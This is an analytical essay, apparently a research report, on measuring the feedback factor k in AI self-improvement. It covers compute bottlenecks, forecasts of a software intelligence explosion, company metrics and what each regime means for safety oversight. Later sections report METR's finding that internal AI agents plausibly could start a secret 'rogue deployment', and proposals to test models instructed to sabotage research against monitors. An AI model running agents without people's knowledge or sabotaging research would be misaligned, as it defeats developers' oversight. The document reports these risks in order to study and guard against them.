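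They measured the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity below 1 means ρ is negative and a limit exists. Their first estimate was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and no limit.

Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more computing power, so Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The cost of these experiments rose faster than the cost of staff, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they could not replace the experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but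 statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional labour achieves nothing without additional experiments.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one easier. If discoveries did that, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

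The data can't support such a strong conclusion. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that would put research compute at nine times final training compute. An error in the assumed ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, which it may have. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input the second version is supposed to measure. Headcounts included operations staff, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites.

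Whitfill and Wu found the same contradiction when they varied the sample and the data. They note that the first version has better data, but that if the model were right, adding training compute should not have changed its result. In a later discussion, they accepted that they had left better algorithms, which let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, out of the first version. Assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months reduced the estimated elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That implies a limit of about 270 times, but an elasticity of 1, which implies no limit, is also well within the margin of error. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

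### Davidson's case for weaker limits

Davidson thinks figures from the wider economy exaggerate the problem. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

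The factory data also reflect changes in the number of workers, not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. An AI that chooses better experiments can learn more from each one, and the standard estimates of ρ don't account for this.

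Davidson has accepted another argument, based on history, as a strong objection to the simple formula. Since 2012, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million, while research labour has grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the two are in balance now, computing power must have been extremely scarce relative to labour in 2012. At ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by about 1%, which is hard to believe. Even at ρ = −0.2, the speed-up would have been only about 8%.

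Davidson also replies that researchers need computing power to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the amount each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the effort whatever the value of ρ. The input that was supposed to stop the acceleration is then no longer fixed, and k equals r again. However, this assumes that the same discoveries reduce the computing power needed to train models and to run them by the same proportion. If the computing power needed per experiment falls more slowly than the computing power needed per AI researcher, experiments can still hold progress back.

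A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments are informative. Better algorithms also improve the largest model, so an experiment using 1% of that model's training compute needs as much compute as before, and the company can't run more of them. Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without any apparent slowdown in algorithmic progress.

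That history is limited evidence, because an individual company may have kept its number of experiments steady. Whether it spends $1 million or $100 million on a model, it can spend another 50% on 500 smaller training runs, each costing a thousandth as much as the model. A company could also use better algorithms to run more test models instead of more capable ones, but then it would learn mainly how to make existing abilities cheaper.

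Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, scarce computing power makes little difference until AI labour is around 100,000 times the human contribution. He bases this guess partly on his view, formed in conversations with researchers, that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible, though nobody has measured the maximum. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite limited computing power at 10% to 40%. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

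### Why cheap experiments also raise k

The argument over near-frontier experiments matters for Millidge's proposal. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. If tests at a thousandth of frontier size are as informative as full-size ones, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. Outsiders who want to estimate k from small models also need small runs to predict large ones. If they do, laboratories could learn more from the computing power they have, which would ease the shortage and tend to raise k.

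For example, let ρ be −0.2 and r be 3, and suppose AI labour has grown a thousandfold while experimental compute has stayed the same. Then k is 0.6. If researchers get better at extrapolating and can learn the same information from experiments a hundredth of the size, their effective compute grows a hundredfold. This raises k to about 1.16, above the threshold of 1, with no new chips and no change in the AI.

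This applies only to an improvement in extrapolation. If small runs have always predicted large ones equally well, past growth already includes the benefit, and Whitfill and Wu note that a constant factor doesn't change their estimate of substitution. Small runs can also make one kind of prediction well and the other badly. They might show which optimiser is best for a large model and still give the wrong k. Or the gains from self-training might shrink at the same rate in every model, so small runs would give the right k, while new architectures still need testing at full size.

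If k in small models doesn't predict k in larger ones, outsiders can't use it to make a forecast, but they have some reason to think that laboratories also need large experiments. Scale-dependent inventions such as the Transformer also suggest this. If k in small models does predict k in larger ones, a low measured k is more trustworthy, but there is one less reason to expect k to stay low.

### Data, judgement and time

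*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names training data as another input, besides chips, whose slow growth could hold back software. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the text used in the main training run from data for later stages, such as problems with automatic checkers. Better filtering of the text seems to bring a gain only once. The later-stage data may be easier to keep producing, and AI systems could help design it. Data could therefore limit k in fields where checking is difficult, but have little effect on it in programming.

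Human judgement may be harder to replace. In an Interconnects essay on "lossy self-improvement", Nathan Lambert argues that agents are good at improving a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of the later training stages lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that automatic model design attracted enthusiasm during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed how he worked.

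Lambert doubts that large numbers of agents will make up for this. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone can for 300. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a task that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go. If people must do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast. Company politics is a smaller obstacle. Managers decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to give agents billions of dollars' worth for their own experiments.

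If AI took over half of the human tenth, leaving a twentieth, the maximum speed-up would rise to twenty times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better technology: more AI research from each chip, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. With the first effect alone, those tasks eventually limit progress. By design, the model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether a lack of chips would become the next obstacle.

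The losses Lambert describes could be large even if k is above 1. His forecast that progress will look closer to linear than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. For instance, a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in the capability measure that Cunningham and colleagues use.

Time is a further constraint, and money can't always relieve it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is about how hard it is to do research in parallel. If a company has to train a model for a month to judge each change, and each change builds on the last, it completes twelve rounds a year however many agents it runs. This limits growth mainly by making each round take longer. It also lowers k if impatient developers adopt changes before testing them properly and so lose part of the gain. Burtsev would count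 that loss as lower closure.

### Revenue as a second loop

All of these limits are based on a fixed supply of chips. Over a longer period, companies use the money that better AI earns to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the effects that research in one sector has on others. In its model, growth becomes explosive if all the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result if automation advanced fast enough.

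Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the condition that can be combined with their calibration. Let y be the percentage by which a company's spending on chips rises when capability rises by 1%. The new chips can train larger models or run more research. With their values of 6.5 for c and 1 for r, and two thirds of research effort coming from computing power, the strength of all the loops together is roughly

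0.56 + 6.5y + 4.3y

The first number is the k of the software loop from the economic calibration, the second term is the effect of more training chips, and the third is the effect of more research chips. The total exceeds 1 if y is above about 0.04, meaning that each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to increase the money for chips by about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 took more than a year, so revenue has grown by at least 7% per point. If capability gains caused all of that growth and spending on chips grew at the same rate, the total would be about 1.3.

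That is probably too generous. Revenue also grows because more customers adopt models that already exist, and AI companies still finance most of their spending with investors' money. A single company can buy chips without much effect on their price, but the industry can't expand faster than factories and power stations allow. Local opposition can also interfere. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Still, the calculation shows that a software loop with k well below 1 could be part of a larger loop with k above 1.

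The larger loop is slower, and its parts have different delays. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as three separate feedback loops. A self-training experiment on a small model contains only the software loop.

### Experiments on labour and computing power

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of old data will not settle the dispute and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. They also want to test whether methods from small training runs work in large ones, and to separate the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms. They concede that few organisations have the budget for a test at frontier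 scale.

Researchers have since done part of this work. Gundlach's and Patel's teams have measured how algorithms and data behave at several small scales. But no one has published an experiment that allocates computing power at random, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking companies to vary labour and computing power this way. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents as the labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

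The managers' answers would have to be implausibly exact to distinguish between values of ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone speeds up research by 41% if ρ is 0, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 38% if it is −0.4. Yet if labour kept growing, research speed would have no limit in the first case, a limit of 32 times today's speed in the second and a limit of 6 times in the third. The differences become visible only when labour grows a hundredfold, which makes research 10, 6 and 4 times as fast as today. No company can hire a hundred times as many researchers for an experiment, but it could run a hundred times as many agents on a fixed number of experimental chips.

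One recent experiment moves in this direction. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, made Claude Opus 5 think longer between experiments. The agent could not sit idle until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the same model at its normal maximum effort, a gain equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress between models, but the total cost rose by 53%.

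Davidson expects this kind of substitution, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have achieved nothing or even done harm. On the central estimate, buying 38% more experimental compute would also have been cheaper, raising the total cost by at most 38% if the agent needed no extra thinking to use it. More thinking would be worth its price mainly to a laboratory that couldn't get more chips. Repeating the test with ten and a hundred times as much thinking, at several fixed levels of experimental compute, would show whether the gains level off, and whether they do so sooner when chips are scarce.

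## From an estimate of k to a forecast of near-term risk

Even if k is known exactly, forecasting when an AI system will be able to do serious harm requires four more quantities: how long each round takes, how capable the system already is, how many rounds k stays above 1, and the capability at which the harm becomes possible.

### What has to be added to k

Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a model's capability by 2 points on some scale, and that one harm becomes possible 10 points above the present level and a worse one at 30 points above. The table shows how many rounds it takes to reach each level if k stays constant.

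| k | Rounds to gain 10 points | Rounds to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | never | never |
| 0.9 | 7 | never |
| 1.05 | 5 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 8 |

At k = 0.9, the process can add almost 20 points before it dies out. It reaches the nearer danger only two rounds later than a process with k = 1.05. Whether k is above or below 1 therefore matters a great deal for distant dangers but much less for near ones.

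Seven rounds take seven weeks if a system rewrites the software around itself every week, but three and a half years if each round needs a new model that takes six months to develop. k may also change from one round to the next. If k is 1.2 for the first four rounds and each later gain is half the one before, the total levels off at about 14 points, which is past the first danger but well short of the second.

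AI models may already be capable enough to cause some harms. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). That risk would remain even if k were zero.

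The loop may also raise some dangerous abilities long before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to come first in tasks that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, so it could make cyberattacks easier well before it helped with laboratory biology. Burtsev adds that a shortage of physical infrastructure can limit how much capability a developer can deploy, even when the research loop is supercritical.

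### How errors in k carry through

When k is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, which is 5 times at k = 0.80, 10 times at 0.90 and 20 times at 0.95. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. An experimenter who measures 0.90 with a standard error of 0.05 therefore knows little about the final total. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 2% chance that k is 1 or more. This chance makes the average forecast infinite, so a forecaster should report the median total and the chance that k is 1 or more separately.

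An error in k matters much less over a few rounds than over many, as the table for the chain-reaction model showed. After five years with one round a year, k = 0.95 and k = 1.05 still give similar totals, but with one round a month the totals are 19 and 354 times the first gain. A rough estimate of k may therefore be good enough for a near-term forecast only if rounds are slow.

Extrapolating k to larger models adds a second error. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the last, give k values of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.91. At the historical growth rate of training compute, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. If k keeps rising by 0.03 per tenfold increase, it will reach 1 in about four and a half years. If it rises by 0.06 instead, it will reach 1 in a little over two years, and if it stops rising, it will never reach 1.

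If each value has a standard error of 0.03, the slope has a standard error of about 0.02, and the data can't exclude either zero or 0.06. Doubling the number of runs would just about exclude both at the usual 95% level. But more runs would not rule out a new loop that only larger models can complete.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is one attempt to combine speed, feedback and limits. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years.

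Both figures apply only after AI has taken over all AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this stage as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They assume that from then on the number of chips stays fixed and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The simulation draws its main inputs at random from wide ranges.

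| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Return to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 factors of ten |
| Doublings of the pace when parallel research labour doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

In this model, r equals k because r already allows for the fixed supply of experimental compute and research labour grows in proportion to software quality. r falls a little with every doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has accounted for half of all AI progress, so three years of AI progress in one year requires six years' worth of software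 progress.

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from surveys. Five researchers estimated how much this much extra labour would speed up overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. Other methods gave 15, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious. They also note that weaker AI systems will probably have found the easy improvements before full automation.

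The median r of 1.2 comes from a series of judgement-based adjustments to 1.4, the estimate for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden double that estimate because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and multiply it by 1.45 for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut the result by about a quarter because experimental compute would stop growing, then by 44% because researchers would no longer get larger hardware to invent algorithms for, and then by 30% because returns will probably fall before AI can do all the research. The factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would give an r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 about 1.5, so the choice determines whether the central case is barely critical or clearly supercritical.

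The limit on software is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, whereas a human lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would make training about 10,000 times more efficient. They allow for another four to ten orders of magnitude from better data and learning methods, and admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

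They tested two variations. The first allowed for the time it takes to train each new generation of models, which hardly changed the results. The second let AI speed up research gradually before full automation. This raised the chance of ten years' progress in one from 17% to 32%, although it also used more optimistic values for r and the limit. In both, the chance of three years' progress in one stayed close to 60%.

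The forecast is more sensitive to the dispute over computing power. The model sets ρ = 0 in the formula that combines labour and compute. At ρ = −0.4, research could never exceed 5.7 times today's speed, which would be just short of the sixfold average needed to fit three years of progress into one. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

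Forecasters who did not assume full automation gave lower odds. In a METR study published the same month, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave an 8% chance. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but much of the gap may come from doubt that full automation will arrive by 2029.

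### Why a k below 1 is not an all-clear

In about 40% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, r starts below 1. Suppose full automation makes software progress eight times as fast and r stays at 0.8. By their formula, software then doubles about 19 times in the first year and 9 times in the second, compared with four times a year before full automation. Progress slows, but the first year still brings more than two years of AI progress at the old rate. A large enough initial speed-up could produce more than three years of progress in one year without k ever exceeding 1.

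In practice, outside investment also continues. If new chips, staff and data add 5 points of capability every year and k is 0.5, total progress settles at 10 points a year, because the loop multiplies each outside contribution by 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.8, it settles at 25 points a year. So progress can become several times faster as k rises, even if the process stays subcritical.

This makes a measured speed-up hard to interpret. In the earlier calculation for Anthropic, AI contributed a factor of 1.74 to the acceleration. If the loop has settled, 1/(1 − k) equals 1.74 and k is 0.43. If only the software half of progress sped up, its factor would be about 2.5 and k would be 0.6. But this calculation can't test whether k is below 1, because any finite speed-up gives a value below 1. The doubling could also be the start of a supercritical process that will never settle.

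### What each regime would mean for safety work

Safety researchers usually have to find a fault, work out its cause and test a repair. If that takes six months, AI would advance by six months of progress at the 2024 pace before the repair was ready. If AI were progressing twice as fast, it would advance by what took a year at the 2024 pace, and if three times as fast, by what took eighteen months.

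If k is well below 1, progress depends mainly on investment, which outsiders can partly observe and governments can limit. Researchers then have the best chance of learning from failures, and containment that works on one generation of models may need only modest changes for the next. Safety work could still fall behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety is harder to measure than capability and may therefore be harder to speed up with AI.

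If k is above 1 and each round takes months, every generation brings a larger jump than the last. Containment can still give developers time, but they have to test it against abilities that current models don't yet have. Chan and colleagues propose a test that would help, in which a company instructs a model to sabotage research in a controlled environment and records how often its monitoring catches the attempt. If rounds take only days or weeks, there is little time for trial and error, so safeguards have to work the first time. Automatic monitors must also be allowed to stop the process before people have met to discuss it.

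Human review is a safeguard, but it also limits k. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, checking code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. Dropping the checks would get more of the AI's work into the next model sooner, which would raise k or shorten the round, but the company would give up control. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. AI can widen this gap by producing more work than people can read, or narrow it by helping them read it.

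Waiting for proof that k has passed 1 would be a poor rule for when to slow down. If k is 1.2 and each round takes three months, a company that spent a year confirming its estimate would then have to control a process with about twice the gain per round. With a standard error of 0.05, slowing down at a measured value of 0.90 would leave only about a 2% chance that k had already reached 1, though it would also cause some unnecessary delays.

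How development is slowed also matters. In Burtsev's simple model, limiting staff or chips slows progress without changing the regime, but requiring people to approve AI contributions can make the system less critical. One company can't control its competitors, and laboratories can be supercritical as a group. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a global mechanism, with verification, to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

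### Which measurements would help

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like companies to publish. The table groups the metrics and data most relevant to k by the part of the loop they would help measure.

| Part of the loop | Metrics from Chan and colleagues | Data requested by Cunningham and colleagues |
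|---|---|---|
| Return to research (r) | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score; number of researchers | Training compute of models since 2024; spending on staff, experiments and running AI |
| Effect of capability on research effort (u) | Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams; staff surveys | Randomised trials of better models; AI's share of technical advances |
| Effect of efficiency on capability (c) | None directly | Algorithmic efficiency at several scales |
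| Share of AI work that survives checking (closure) | Share of AI-produced code and analyses with defects | None directly |
| Money for chips and data | None directly | Revenue over time; how financing costs respond to better models |

Most of Chan and colleagues' other metrics concern oversight, including how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, which actions it may take without approval, and how often it tries to subvert real research. Some of the 14 metrics are easy to collect, such as the number of researchers and the division of computing power between activities. Tracing defects to AI-written code takes much more work. Because many of the figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals.

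Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their staff between researchers and engineers, and how much they spend on data. They would like results from agents working alone on real training problems, and figures for the returns to spending on agents, people and mixed teams. The division of research spending would be especially useful, because both r and the budget-based estimate of u depend on it.

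### What the companies report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI R&D work AI leads. Claude led 26% of this work by the company's count (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own September post on the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February, and noted that Anthropic's models had made the ratings. The index bears on u but doesn't measure it, because it doesn't show how much faster the next model arrives. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of a twofold acceleration would have to come from help with the work people still lead.

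OpenAI's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a different set of figures: the number of experiments, the use of coding agents, and success rates and human interventions for tasks of different lengths. These figures describe what agents can contribute and how much of it needs human help. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month. If he is right, agents working alone may have added little to the self-improvement loop, but their help to researchers could still have grown.

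Neither company has said what value of these metrics would make it limit automation, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic does have a test for whether the pace of progress itself has doubled and stayed doubled.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided outside evidence on that test in November. Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

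Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The central estimate is close to two, but the interval extends well below it, and one year is a short test of whether the faster pace will last. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

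The scores measure the output of the whole research system, including its chips, staff and methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but other causes are harder to exclude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore produce a similar acceleration even if AI is not speeding up research.

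Staff surveys measure something closer to u, but they are weak evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured pace only doubled. METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

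All of these figures depend on what the companies choose to measure and disclose. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic's redactions limit what METR's report reveals. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the information leaves outsiders unable to check the 80% attributed to AI. McCandlish promised a further company report on the pace of progress and on where Anthropic stands relative to its own safety policy.

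### Watching the frontier or extrapolating from small models

Frontier measurements have a clear advantage over Millidge's proposal because they cover the loop that people are worried about. But each generation of models adds only one gain to the series, and the company changes its chips, staff and data at the same time. Public data also lag. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's included new models.

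Experiments on small models avoid these problems, and anyone with modest resources can check the results. The experiments could also give earlier warning than watching only the newest model, which may show a company that k has passed 1 only after it has happened. In the invented example, a trend from 0.85 to 0.91 pointed to a threshold more than four years away. But the warning is of little use if the frontier loop depends on work that small models can't do.

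Using the two methods together could reveal when that happens. Suppose experiments on small models suggest that k should rise by 0.03 for each tenfold increase in training compute, but a company finds a rise of 0.20 between two of its own models whose training compute differs by a factor of ten. If its staff and its supply of chips for experiments stayed about the same, the most likely explanation would be a form of self-improvement that the small models lacked. The company would then have good reason to stop relying on the small-model forecast and to tighten its safeguards before training the next model.
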